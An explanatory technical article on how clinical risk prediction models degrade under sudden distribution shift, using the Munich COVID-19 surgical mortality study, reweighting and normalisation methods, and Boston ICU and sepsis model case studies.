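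The formula gives intervals of 0.13–0.36 for January to March and 0.01–0.28 for April and May when applied to the mean AUPRs in Kagerbauer and colleagues' study. These intervals are probably too wide. In Boyd and colleagues' simulations, they contained the true value more often than the nominal 95% of the time, although most of those simulations had an event rate of 10% rather than 1%. Even so, a fall from 0.22 to 0.07 with this few deaths is weak evidence of a loss anywhere near 69%.

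The starting figure of 0.22, for January to March, was also unusually high, probably partly by luck. On the held-out patients from 2014 to 2019, about 167 of whom died, the mean AUPR was 0.12, and a fall from 0.12 to 0.07 is about 40%. The models may really have improved by early 2020, because the hospital was recording its data more completely, but Andonov and colleagues' XGBoost model never exceeded 0.18 in the three periods after the first wave, when records were at least as complete.

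For a two-month comparison with 22 deaths, AUPR's emphasis on the top of the ranking is not worth its loss of precision. *Resolving power* (2023) raises the general question of whether this tradeoff is worthwhile in small samples with rare events.

### What "stable mortality" can mean

Kagerbauer and colleagues found no significant change in mortality, but the 95% interval for the first wave is wide, at 0.6% to 1.5%. The interval for January to March is about 0.8% to 1.3%.

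The ratio of the two mortality rates is 0.96, with an interval from 0.58 to 1.58, so mortality may have fallen by as much as 42% or risen by as much as 58%. The data rule out a doubling but not a rise of 25%, which would have meant about 29 deaths instead of the expected 23. Chance alone moves such a count by about five in either direction. The hospital would need about 28,000 patients in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.25%. At the pace of the first wave, that would take two years.

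### Covariate shift or concept drift?

Kagerbauer and colleagues think covariate shift is the most likely cause of the loss, though they also see signs of concept drift. Their evidence for covariate shift comes from the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between an input's cumulative distributions in two groups. Every input that the best models shared differed significantly between the 2014–2019 patients and the first-wave patients.

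That shows the inputs changed, but not that the change made the models worse. Many inputs had already changed before the wave. Among patients with a recorded ASA score, the share in grade III, meaning severe disease, was 19.6% in 2014–2019, 25.2% in January to March 2020 and 26.2% in April and May. Body mass index was missing for 32.6%, 17.3% and 21.5% of patients in the same periods. Yet the models had a higher AUROC in January to March than on the held-out patients from earlier years, so inputs can evidently change a lot without reducing accuracy.

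The paper's tests do not show this earlier change. The printed p-value for missing body mass index in January to March is 0.711, but a gap of 15 percentage points among so many patients would give a p-value far below 0.001 if the test compared the groups named in the table. *Correction* (Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues, 2024) confirms which groups the test is supposed to compare and lists only typesetting errors and a typo, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

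The evidence for concept drift is weaker still. It consists of a change in which inputs the best models used. For instance, the best neural network before the wave relied mainly on surgical codes, and the best one during it on consultations and laboratory values. But choosing the best of many models on 22 deaths depends partly on luck, so a different model would probably come out best even if nothing had changed. Many inputs also carry much the same information, because the researchers deliberately kept near-duplicates, such as two measures of red blood cells. Two models can therefore use different inputs and still capture the same relationship between patients and risk. Even before the pandemic, the best models of the different families shared only 8 of their 100 most important inputs.

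Separating the two causes would require outcomes from comparable patients in both periods, because analysts can compare the risk for given inputs only where those inputs occur in both (*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, 2023). Data quality may also have changed, and *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a further possible cause that can act together with the others. Twenty-two deaths are too few to show how much each of the three possible causes contributed.

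The hospital could still estimate the effect of case mix without using the deaths, by calculating the model-based c-statistic for the April and May patients. This is the AUROC that would be expected if the model's predicted risks were correct. The AutoML tool oversampled deaths during training, which inflates predicted risks, so the researchers would first have to recalibrate the predictions on earlier patients. An expected AUROC near 0.87 would support their interpretation. If the expected AUROC stayed near 0.92, the cause would have to be a changed risk for given inputs or chance.

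### Checking a reported drop

When events are rare, the certainty of a measured fall depends more on the number of events in each period than on the total number of patients. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, repeatedly drew samples of different sizes from a large dataset and concluded that a validation needs at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, regard such rules as only a starting point, because precision also depends on how widely the predictions are spread. By the formula above, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in AUROC from 0.92 to 0.87 requires about 170 events in each period. The Munich hospital had 11 deaths a month during the first wave, and at that rate would have needed about 15 months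 to reach 170.

The next step is to resample the patients. For each period, you sample with replacement from the patients who died, keeping the number of deaths the same, and do likewise for the survivors. You then calculate the AUROC for both periods and take the difference. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If there are many models, you score them all on the same sample and average the results before taking the difference, so that the number of models cannot shrink the interval. If some patients have more than one record, you sample patients with all their records instead of sampling single records.

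Sabzevari, Marateb and colleagues (2026), in *Competing Risk Prediction of COVID-19 Hospital Mortality*, used this kind of resampling to compare two groups of patients in Barcelona, one with 256 deaths and the other with 69. The AUROC was 0.025 lower in the second group, with an interval from 0.085 lower to 0.031 higher. Intervals from resampling can be misleadingly narrow when there are only about 20 events. Boyd and colleagues found this for AUPR, where their log-odds formula is safer.

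A final check is to compare the drop with the model's ordinary variation over periods of similar length. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, followed a model in Amsterdam that predicts whether a blood culture will show an infection. There were about 34 positive cultures a month. The model's monthly AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.86 and its AUPR from 0.26 to 0.50 within one year, but no month fell outside the limits expected from chance.

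Yearly figures vary much less than monthly ones. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports yearly AUROCs from 2018 to 2021 for models of kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two hospitals, with standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.005. A fall of 0.05, which is unremarkable in Amsterdam's monthly figures, would be at least ten times those standard deviations.

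In Munich, the researchers could train a model on data up to the end of 2016 and score it on the 18 two-month periods from 2017 to 2019, each with about 25 deaths. If performance in several of those periods was as poor as in April and May 2020, there would be little reason to blame the pandemic for the drop.

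## Weighting the training data towards recent or similar cases

The Munich researchers took three precautions to prevent the fall in performance. Two relied on recency weighting, which makes newer patients count for more in training than older ones. Neither worked, and neither could have been expected to, because every patient in the training data came from before the pandemic. Recency weighting becomes useful once outcomes from the changed population are available. Importance weighting gives more weight to old patients who resemble the new ones, whatever their date, and needs no new outcomes.

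### Three kinds of weights and what they cost

Training normally looks for the model with the smallest total error, with each case counting once. With weights, it minimises Σ w · error, where w is the weight of each case. According to the documentation of *H2O AutoML*, the tool used in Munich, a weight of 2 is equivalent to repeating the case, and a weight of 0 is equivalent to leaving it out. For a case from day n of N, which is now a days old, the usual choices are:

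- Linear weights: w = n/N
- Exponential weights with a half-life of h days: w = 2^(−a/h)
- A time window of W days: w = 1 if a is less than W, and 0 otherwise

Unequal weights make a model less precise, because it depends more on fewer cases. The effective sample size measures this cost:

Effective sample size = (Σw)² ÷ Σw²

The effective sample size is (Σw)² ÷ Σw². For linear weights, Σw is about N/2 and Σw² about N/3, so it is about (N²/4) ÷ (N/3), or three quarters of N. For exponential weights with half-life h and a long history, Σw is about 1.44h and Σw² is half of that, so the effective sample size is about 2.89h. For a window of W examples, it is W.

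The next table applies these formulas to a hospital with 2,040 days of records, 50 operations a day and a death rate of 1%, which means one death every two days.

| Weights | Effective days | Effective deaths | Share of weight on the last 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2,040 | 1,020 | 3% |
| Linear | 1,530 | 765 | 6% |
| Exponential, half-life of one year | 1,010 | 505 | 11% |
| Window of 214 days | 214 | 107 | 28% |
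| Exponential, half-life of 60 days | 173 | 87 | 50% |
| Window of 60 days | 60 | 30 | 100% |

Linear weights have a mild effect. They lower the average age of a training case from 1,020 days to 680, and the last two months still have only 6% of the weight. A short half-life or window shifts the weight much further towards recent cases, but leaves few deaths to learn from. The effective sample size measures only precision, so old cases count towards it even if similar patients no longer come to the hospital.

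### The two Munich experiments

Kagerbauer and colleagues trained 62 models with linear weights over the 2,040 days from June 2014 to December 2019. They trained another 272 models on only the 214 days from June to December 2019, which covered 11,161 patients. If those patients died at the average rate for 2014–2019, there were about 90 deaths, which is very few for models that could choose among 2,775 inputs.

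Both groups of models lost accuracy in the first wave. On the pre-pandemic patients from January to March 2020, the linear weights made the neural networks clearly worse and left the other families mostly unaffected. The short window slightly lowered AUROC on those patients and lowered AUPR in most of the models, and it did not protect accuracy during the pandemic. A few models lost less accuracy than the rest or even improved, but most of these had done badly before the pandemic.

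The failure of both methods is not strong evidence that the shift was sudden, though the researchers took it as a further sign of this. Recency weighting would also have failed if the new patients were harder to tell apart, or if the 22 deaths happened to be unusual. With so few deaths, the experiments could also have missed a modest benefit.

### Weighting cases and multiplying inputs

The experiment with linear weights may not have tested recency weighting. Kagerbauer and colleagues write that they weighted the "input features" with the factor n/2040 and trained the models on the result. If this is literally what they did, the age of a 70-year-old from day 1,020 was halved to 35, and the case still counted as one full case in training. H2O has a separate setting for case weights, *weights_column*, which changes how much each case's error counts without changing the inputs.

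The two procedures give different models even when nothing has shifted. Suppose the outcome is always exactly twice the input, the input varies in the same way every day, and the model is a straight line through zero. Weighting the cases gives a least-squares slope of 2, whatever the weights. Multiplying the inputs by n/N gives a slope of 2 · Σw ÷ Σw², which is 2 · (N/2) ÷ (N/3), or 3. The model was fitted to shrunken inputs, so its predictions for new patients, whose inputs are full size, are 50% too high.

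The published results fit either procedure. Shrinking the inputs would do the tree-based models little harm, because many of the Munich inputs are yes-or-no codes and a decision tree only has to separate zero from anything above zero. It would harm neural networks more, because they use the size of each input, and the neural networks did suffer more. But real case weights could also have harmed them. According to H2O's documentation, weights other than 0 and 1 are difficult to handle properly in neural networks. For these models, the software draws cases at random according to their weights instead of multiplying the errors.

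The researchers say their code is on GitHub, and it should show which procedure they used. Unless it shows that they used real case weights, the 62 models are weak evidence about linear weighting. The short-window experiment doesn't have this ambiguity.

### Why recency cannot anticipate a break

Giving more weight to data from December 2019 brings a model closer to the best model for that month. This helps in April 2020 only to the extent that April 2020 is more like December 2019 than like earlier years. Some things in Munich changed gradually, such as how completely staff recorded the ASA score, and recent data reflect those changes better. The postponement of elective surgery did not continue any earlier trend, so no choice of weights could have revealed it.

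Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Varying Propensity Score to Bridge the Gap between the Past and Present*, express this limit as an inequality. For any measure of error that never exceeds 1 in size:

Expected error tomorrow ≤ expected error today + 2 · distance between today's and tomorrow's data

The distance is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. Better weights can reduce the first term, today's error, but they don't affect the second, which is small when data change gradually and can be large after an abrupt shift.

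### Once new outcomes arrive

Sixty days after a break, the new patients make up about 3% of the hospital's records, so retraining with equal weights hardly changes the model. If each record's weight halves every 60 days and the flow of patients is steady, the new patients have half of the total weight. If the flow drops from 50 patients a day to 37, as it did in Munich, their share is 42%. At the steady flow, the effective sample is still about 173 days of patients, or about 87 deaths, compared with 30 deaths for a model trained only on the last 60 days.

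Keeping some old cases can improve an estimate even when they are misleading. Suppose that the risk of death for emergency patients has dropped from 3% to 2.2%, and that 500 emergency patients have had operations since. An estimate from the new patients alone is right on average, but has a standard error of 0.66 percentage points. The old figure of 3% has almost no random error, but is 0.8 points too high. The average of the two is 0.4 points too high and has a standard error of 0.33 points, for a typical error of √(0.4² + 0.33²), or 0.52 points, which is smaller than that of either figure alone. After 2,500 new patients, the new data alone have a standard error of 0.29 points and are better than the average. The best weights therefore change as new cases accumulate, and a half-life that suits the second month is too long or too short a year later.

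These methods require outcomes to arrive quickly. For a bank with two-year loans, a 60-day half-life would put most of the weight on loans whose outcome is still unknown.

The grocery delivery company Instacart uses a model to predict whether a product will be on the shelf of a given store. The company learns the outcomes within hours, because the people who collect the orders mark each item as found or not found. In *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, Vanian (2020) reported from an interview with the company's machine-learning director that a measure of the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% after customers began to stockpile in mid-March 2020. Instacart had been training the model on several weeks of data and cut this to at most ten days. By June the measure was back to about 85%.

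In this real case, a recovery followed the shorter window, but it is unclear how much the window contributed. Instacart also retuned the model's settings and began updating its predictions every hour instead of every three hours. Stockpiling may have eased as well, and there was no unchanged model for comparison. Instacart had far more data than a hospital would. Its workers scan millions of items a day, whereas ten days in Munich would give about 500 patients and 5 deaths.

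Even with so much data, Instacart found retraining alone too slow because, by its own account, its models needed many observations to adapt to abrupt changes. In the meantime, the company changed the probability above which it offered an item for sale, with separate thresholds for different retailers, places and kinds of product. A hospital could similarly change its alarm threshold within a day, although this would not improve the ranking of patients.

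### Keeping old cases in case they become relevant again

Training only on a short window of recent data discards the older data from normal times. When the postponed knee replacements return, the last 60 days of data will contain almost none. Hentschel, Haas and Tian (2018), in *Temporally-Biased Sampling for Online Model Management*, object to windows for this reason, giving holidays and stock market drops as examples of events that disrupt a pattern only temporarily. They also cite research on Twitter in which a sliding window missed almost a quarter of the most influential users because they had gone quiet for a while.

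Their alternative is to retrain on a random sample in which older cases become steadily rarer. For two cases that arrived k batches apart, the older one's chance of being in the sample is e^(−λk) times the newer one's. With λ = 0.058, for example, the half-life is 12 batches, and about 10% of the cases from 40 batches ago remain. In the simplest version, every new case enters the sample and then stays with probability e^(−λ) each time another batch arrives.

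The size of such a sample depends on how fast cases arrive. Hentschel and colleagues therefore designed a version that never exceeds a set limit, even if cases arrive irregularly. The sample can still shrink when few cases come in, as it would in a hospital that has postponed its operations. They consider this useful because a very small sample indicates that there is too little new data to retrain on and that the current model should stay in place.

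Sampling saves computing time when there are billions of records. A hospital with 100,000 records can keep them all and weight them, which is more precise. With a half-life of 60 days, a sample contains about 87 days' worth of cases, half of the 173 effective days that weighting gives. Six months after a break, an eighth of that sample would come from before it, or about 540 patients, of whom about 5 died. Those cases are enough for a model to estimate how common knee replacements used to be, but too few to train it to predict who dies after one.

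Instacart also returned to using older data. The design it later described estimates an item's usual availability from 7 to 180 days of records, then adjusts for how the last 30 days or less have differed. The long-run estimate uses the most recent and most local data that provide enough observations, so one window doesn't have to suit every item. A week of data from one store is enough for bananas, but a rarely bought product may need 180 days of sales from the whole country. The same idea could suit a hospital that performs some operations daily and others twice a year.

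### Importance weighting

When only the mix of patients has changed, a patient's date matters less than whether similar patients are still coming in. Importance weighting gives each old case a weight equal to the density ratio, which shows how much more common its inputs have become:

w(x) = P(X = x) among new cases ÷ P(X = x) among old cases

With these weights, the average error over the old cases equals the expected average error on the new ones, if the risk for given inputs has stayed the same. In the earlier blood pressure example, the shares of patients with low, normal and high pressure went from 2%, 50% and 48% to 25%, 50% and 25%, so the weights are 12.5, 1 and 0.52.

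With many inputs, most combinations occur only once, so nobody can count how common each one is. The usual solution is to train a second model, a classifier, to tell old cases from new ones. If c(x) is its predicted probability that a case with inputs x is new, then:

w(x) = c(x) ÷ (1 − c(x)) × number of old cases ÷ number of new cases

For instance, 10,000 old patients would include 200 with low blood pressure, and 1,000 new ones would include 250. The classifier should then learn that c is 250/450 for patients with low blood pressure. The odds are 1.25, and multiplying by 10 gives 12.5, as before.

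The classifier needs the new patients' inputs but not their outcomes. A hospital could therefore use importance weighting within weeks of a break, and a bank would not have to wait two years to see who repays. The method rests on several assumptions, however:

- The risk for given inputs has not changed. If staff start ordering blood as a precaution, an order no longer means what it did, and old patients with orders will mislead the model at any weight.
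- Every kind of new patient also occurred among the old ones. No weight can make up for a kind of patient who is missing from the data.
- The classifier's probabilities are accurate, including for rare kinds of patient, where errors have the largest effect on the weights.

Weighting also cannot make a model fit a relationship that its functional form cannot represent. In the blood pressure example, the best straight line for the new patients is flat and predicts 3% for everyone. Importance weighting would therefore correct the average prediction, but the AUROC would stay at 0.5.

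### How quickly importance weights use up the data

Density ratios average 1 over the old cases, so the effective share of the old data is 1 divided by the average squared weight. In the blood pressure example this share is 27%, so 10,000 old patients give about as much precision as 2,700 unweighted ones. The loss is proportionally greater for the deaths, which matter more for precision. The old data include 300 deaths, but the 8 among patients with low pressure now have a third of the deaths' total weight, which reduces the effective number of deaths to 64.

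In Munich, weighting by type of admission alone would have reduced the effective sample size by only 2%. The elective and emergency shares each changed by only five or six percentage points, so the weights would have been close to 1. But the researchers had 2,775 inputs, and the reductions from small shifts compound. If one normally distributed input shifts by 0.2 standard deviations, the effective sample size is e^(−0.04), or 96%, of the actual one. If 100 independent inputs each shift by that much, it is e^(−4), or less than 2%. The 102,666 Munich patients would then be equivalent to about 1,900, with some 15 deaths.

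It therefore makes sense to build the classifier from a few inputs that matter for the outcome, such as age and type of operation, and to leave out those that only reveal the date, such as a new form. Another option is to cap the weights, as Elayan and colleagues do at 1, so that earlier patients can lose influence but not gain it. Capping gives steadier estimates but only a partial correction. Their "effective sample size" is the sum of the weights, which is smaller than the figure from the formula above whenever the weights are at most 1 and some lie strictly between 0 and 1.

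Fakoor and colleagues extend the classifier to many periods by adding the date to its inputs. The classifier then estimates how common a case's inputs were at each date, so that the case's weight reflects how much more or less common those inputs are now than when the case arrived. They designed this method for data that change gradually and state that it depends on there being no abrupt changes.

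### Measured gains in health records

Elayan and colleagues tested importance weighting on data from 166,394 Swedish heart attack patients, 351 of whom had a cardiac arrest outside hospital within 90 days of discharge. They created an artificial shift by treating patients aged 18–80 as the old population and patients aged 57–103 as the new one. They compared a weighted model with one trained on all patients with equal weight and one trained only on new patients.

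They judged calibration by the calibration slope, which is ideally 1 and falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme. With 20,000 new patients, which they calculated were too few to train on alone, the weighted model had the best slope, 0.98. With all 73,660 new patients, the model trained only on those patients had a better slope than the weighted model, 0.95 against 0.92. The model trained on all patients equally had the highest AUROC in both cases, so weighting improved calibration in this test but not the ranking of patients.

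When the age ranges of the old and new populations did not overlap, the weights of patients from the old population fell to almost zero, and the weighted model was the same as the one trained only on new patients. With 20,000 new patients, both models had a slope of 0.77. The method correctly discarded patients who resembled none of the new ones, but this left too little data for training.

Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, studied a real shift, the change of disease codes in the United States in October 2015. They used insurance claims to predict heart failure and stroke in patients with coronary artery disease. They searched directly for weights, rather than training a classifier, so that diagnosis codes were as common among the earlier patients as in the first three months after the change. The weights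 also had to match the two groups' medical histories, as compressed by a neural network. They tested the models on patients from 2016 onwards.

The weights raised the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) for all six types of neural network, both diseases and all three prediction periods, but only by 0.002 to 0.020. The study had equal numbers of patients with and without the disease, so chance level was about 0.5, and most scores were between 0.57 and 0.72.

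Keeping the old data mattered much more. For predicting heart failure a year ahead, a model trained only on data from after the change had an AUROC of 0.58, while one that also used the weighted old records reached 0.66. Over all six tasks, the improvement averaged about 17%. Much of this improvement probably comes from having many more patients, although Lee and colleagues present it as a benefit of their method. The heart failure task had 26,408 training patients from before the change and only 1,706 from the three months after it.

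### Looking for patterns that stay the same

Other methods try to make a model depend only on patterns that hold in every period. Domain generalisation does this with labelled data from several past periods. Domain adaptation also uses unlabelled inputs from the new period, and typically trains a neural network to represent old and new cases similarly.

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, tested five such methods on intensive-care patients in Boston. They trained neural networks on data from 2008–2016 and tested them on data from 2017–2019, predicting death, a long stay, sepsis and the need for a ventilator. For domain adaptation, they added up to 1,500 new patients without outcomes. Some of the resulting models performed slightly better than models trained in the ordinary way on the pooled years, and others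 slightly worse. When the researchers used the data to choose how strongly to apply each method, the chosen strength was usually very low, and increasing it did not help.

Using more recent training data helped more than domain adaptation did. For sepsis, a model trained on data from 2008–2010 would have missed 5 of 11 cases among 100 patients admitted in 2017–2019 and raised 32 false alarms. Ordinary training on data from 2008–2016 lowered those numbers to 3 missed cases and 29 false alarms. Adding domain adaptation removed only one more false alarm. The shift in these data built up over a decade, so the study does not directly test a sudden break, but domain adaptation helped so little here that it is not a promising defence against one.

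A later study, *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, instead trains a large neural network on many health records without using outcome labels, then adapts the network to each prediction task.

### Training for the worst mixture of past periods

Worst-case training prepares a model for a range of possible futures by minimising its largest error over that range instead of its average error. The range is hard to choose, because too wide a range makes the model's predictions so conservative that they are poor under today's conditions, while too narrow a range leaves out the conditions that later occur.

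Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, build the range of possible futures from a health system's own past. Their method, ADAPT, first fits a separate regression model for each past year and for the current one. It then mixes these models by taking weighted averages of their coefficients, and keeps only the mixtures that predict well on a set-aside group of current patients. Finally, it chooses the model with the smallest worst-case error, assuming that one of the remaining mixtures describes the future. The second and third steps need only the coefficients from past years, so hospitals do not have to keep or share old patient records.

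The researchers tested ADAPT on predicting suicide attempts among mental health patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. They trained models on earlier years and tested them on 2020. ADAPT had an average AUROC of 0.881, against 0.846 for a model trained on all past data pooled and 0.829 for one trained on a single year. When they moved the models to Duke University's health system, the figures for 2020 were 0.800, 0.771 and 0.758.

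Part of this advantage is unrelated to drift. When the training and test patients came from the same year, ADAPT already scored 0.815 on average, against 0.800 for the pooled model. But ADAPT's performance also declined more slowly. Xiong and colleagues measured this decline as the share of AUROC above 0.5 that a model loses compared with a fresh one. Over two years, ADAPT lost 2.6% on average and the pooled model 5.1%. Over eight years, the losses were 7.7% and 12.1%.

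The performance of maximin, an older worst-case method, fell by only 5.2% over eight years, but its AUROC was the lowest of all the methods, at 0.730, even on patients from its training year. A small decline in performance is of little use if the model performed poorly from the start.

The test year, 2020, included the start of the pandemic, so these results are more relevant to sudden shifts than most. However, two months of poor performance may not show in results for the whole year. The method also assumes that the future will resemble some mixture of the past, and Xiong and colleagues concede that an unprecedented event such as a new pandemic would require additional strategies. If the risk for emergency patients has been between 2.8% and 3.2% in every past year, no average of past models will predict a risk of 2.2%.

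Worst-case training can also use groups of patients instead of years, which suits a sudden change in case mix better. The average error for any mix of elective and emergency patients lies between the errors for the two groups, so a model that keeps the larger error low also keeps the average low for every mix, including one that has never occurred. A hospital can train such a model before the mix changes. This training usually reduces accuracy somewhat for the group that is easier to predict. The guarantee applies to the average error but not to AUROC, which depends on comparisons between the groups, and it fails if the patients within a group change.

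## Normalising the inputs

The third precaution in Munich was normalisation, which means converting inputs to a common scale or common definitions before the model uses them. It did not prevent the fall in performance either. In Boston, however, a form of normalisation restored much of the accuracy that models lost when a hospital replaced its record software. Normalisation can correct for a change in how staff or machines record patient data, but it can also hide a real change in the patients.

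### One scale for all periods, or one for each

The usual way to put numbers on a common scale is the z-transformation:

z = (x − μ) ÷ σ

Here x is the recorded value, μ the mean and σ the standard deviation, so a z of 1 means one standard deviation above average. Common scaling uses the same mean and standard deviation for every period. Separate scaling uses each period's own, so the average patient in any period scores 0, however much the average has moved.

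Kagerbauer and colleagues tried both common and separate scaling. The 46 models they built with common scaling varied less in performance within each model family than the unmodified models had, but performance still fell in the first wave. The smaller variation may only reflect the smaller number of models, since 46 models built with random settings will usually span a narrower range than 269. They also scaled the 2014–2019 data, the January to March data and the April and May data separately, and performance fell again. They note that separate scaling requires data from the pandemic, so no hospital could have applied it in advance. But it doesn't need outcome data, so a hospital could use it within weeks.

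Common scaling could hardly have helped. Of the 269 unmodified models, 232 were random forests or boosted trees, which are built from decision trees and so use only the order of each input's values. If the mean age is 55 and the standard deviation 20, the split "older than 65" becomes "z above 0.5", which selects the same patients. Scale matters for neural networks and for linear models that penalise large coefficients, but H2O standardises numerical inputs for both by default, and standardising twice gives the same result as doing it once. Unless the researchers turned that setting off, these models received the same inputs as before.

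Scaling inputs with a fixed formula can make training easier, but it cannot undo a shift. An age of 70 gets the same z in April 2020 as in 2015, and the model gives the same prediction as it would have without scaling.

Separate scaling changes the inputs but often leaves the ranking of patients unchanged. A linear model adds up its scaled inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient. If the mean of one input rises and the scaling subtracts the new mean, every patient's total changes by the same amount, so AUROC and AUPR do not change. The ranking changes only if the spread of an input changes or the model is not linear. In a tree model, separate scaling moves the splits. Munich's first-wave patients were about two years older, so a split at age 65 would have moved to about 67.

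### What separate scaling repairs and what it damages

Suppose one hospital's laboratory switches from reporting C-reactive protein in milligrams per decilitre to milligrams per litre, which makes every number ten times larger. In the old units, the mean was 1.5 and the standard deviation was 3. At another hospital, the mean age of patients rises from 56 to 66, while the standard deviation stays at 15. The table shows the z-values for one patient in each hospital.

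| Patient | z before the change | z after, common scaling | z after, separate scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-reactive protein of 4.5, now reported as 45 | 1.0 | 14.5 | 1.0 |
| Age 66 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

Separate scaling repairs the laboratory value completely. Without it, the model would treat a moderately raised value as an extraordinary one.

Applying the same procedure to age does harm. A 66-year-old now looks average to the model, as a 56-year-old did before. If the risk of death doubles with every ten years of age, the model predicts half the correct risk for every patient, and so half the deaths that occur. AUROC would not reveal this error, because the ranking of patients stays the same.

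A change in spread can damage the ranking as well. Say a model adds the z-values for age and for a blood test, and the patients' ages have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 15. A 75-year-old with an average test result scores 1.0, and a 60-year-old with a test z-value of 1.2 scores 1.2. The hospital then postpones operations on its youngest and oldest patients, and the standard deviation of age drops to 10. If the new population is scaled separately, the 75-year-old now scores 1.5 and overtakes the 60-year-old, although neither patient has changed.

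Sometimes the units and the patients change together. Suppose the new patients also have more inflammation, and the true mean and standard deviation of C-reactive protein both rise by half, to 22.5 and 45 in the new units. Separate scaling then gives a patient with a value of 45 a z of 0.5, which is too low. Dividing the new values by ten and keeping the old scaling gives the correct z of 1.0. A known conversion is therefore better than one estimated from the current patients. If the higher C-reactive protein values in Munich's first wave meant that patients were sicker, separate scaling removed some of the information needed for prediction.

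Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, tested scaling inputs separately for each hospital instead of each period. They trained a logistic regression on half of 46 US hospitals to predict death and tested it on the other half. AUROC in the test hospitals ranged from 0.69 to 0.93, and the ratio of actual to predicted deaths ranged from 0.56 to 1.43. Rescaling each test hospital's inputs by its own means and standard deviations made no noticeable difference to either measure. All the hospitals belonged to one telemedicine programme, so the scaling probably had few differences in measurement units to correct.

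### When the record software changes

In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston switched its intensive-care record software from CareVue to MetaVision. The new system used different names and codes for every measurement. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. After the switch, a model trained on the old codes would receive no heart-rate data, as if staff had stopped measuring it.

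Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured the effect on models that predict death in intensive care from the first 24 hours of data. Public versions of these records hide the year of treatment, so earlier researchers had mixed all the years together. Nestor and colleagues obtained the real years for 21,877 patients. They retrained each model every year on all the earlier data and tested it on the following year.

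The study compared two main ways of preparing the 181 laboratory values and vital signs. The raw version kept every item code as a separate input. In the grouped version, people with clinical knowledge sorted the codes into 68 concepts, converted the values to common units and averaged them. Both heart rate codes went into one group, and glucose readings from finger pricks, serum and whole blood went into another.

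The table gives AUROCs for the test years from 2003 on. The largest drop is the difference between the AUROC in the first test year and the lowest AUROC in any later year. LSTM and GRU-D are neural networks that read the data hour by hour, and GRU-D also has a mechanism for handling missing values.

| Model | Average, raw | Average, grouped | Largest drop, raw | Largest drop, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
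| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Grouping helped every model, and it cut the random forest's largest drop by about four fifths. For predicting a stay of more than three days, its largest drop shrank from 0.10 to 0.03. Grouping also reduced the share of missing values from over 90% to 78%, which would help a model in any year, so some of the improvement in the averages is unrelated to the software change.

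Nestor and colleagues had already z-transformed all numerical inputs, using means and standard deviations from the training data, but this gave no protection here. Separate scaling would also have failed, because a field that staff no longer fill in has no values to rescale, and a model has learned nothing about a field that was empty in its training data. The models needed items 211 and 220045 mapped to a single input, because both record the same measurement.

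Automatic methods did worse than the experts. Principal component analysis, which compresses many inputs into a few combinations, gave lower AUROCs than the raw codes. A program that matched item descriptions to a standard medical vocabulary helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but not the random forest or the LSTM. When retrained on the raw codes, most models did not recover quickly, and GRU-D began to recover only after about two years of new data.

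The grouping took manual work and applies only to this database, so another hospital would need its own. But a hospital knows the date of a software change well ahead and can prepare the grouping before the switch. This is therefore one of the few sudden shifts that a hospital can fully defend against in advance.

Kagerbauer and colleagues grouped medicines by the first four characters of their international codes and merged the very detailed codes for operations. This did not help their models in Munich, which still lost accuracy because the pandemic changed which patients came to the hospital rather than what the codes meant.

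### Changed diagnosis codes in a sepsis model

*AI Gone Astray*, by Yang, Karstens and colleagues at MIT and the health news site STAT, found a similar problem with diagnosis codes. The team rebuilt two commercial tools that predict sepsis, from Epic and Dascena. The companies' own models are not public, so the team trained new ones with the published lists of inputs and data from about 50,000 intensive-care patients at the same Boston hospital. The models had to predict sepsis six hours ahead from 24 hours of data. The team trained them on patients from 2008–2010 and then left them unchanged.

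The Epic inputs included nine chronic conditions, such as diabetes and heart failure, which the models identified by diagnosis codes. The models could not recognise the new codes that the hospital adopted in October 2015, so the team also trained versions without the nine conditions. The AUROCs below are averages of three runs.

| Model with Epic's inputs | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
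|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Neural network without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Logistic regression without diagnosis codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |

The neural network lost 0.204 with the codes, falling almost to chance. It lost 0.045 without them, so the codes account for more than three quarters of its decline. The logistic regression lost 0.08 with or without them. Yang and colleagues call the code change a major cause of the decline in the models that use Epic's inputs, but their figures support this only for the neural network.

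Removing the codes barely affected the neural network, whose AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.783 when the team mixed all the years together. In the same comparison, logistic regression's AUROC fell from 0.724 to 0.669, so the codes did give that model useful information. Translating old and new codes into the same nine conditions, as Nestor and colleagues did with measurements, would have kept that information. Such a translation is rarely exact, since many diagnostic categories jumped in size when US hospitals switched to the new codes.

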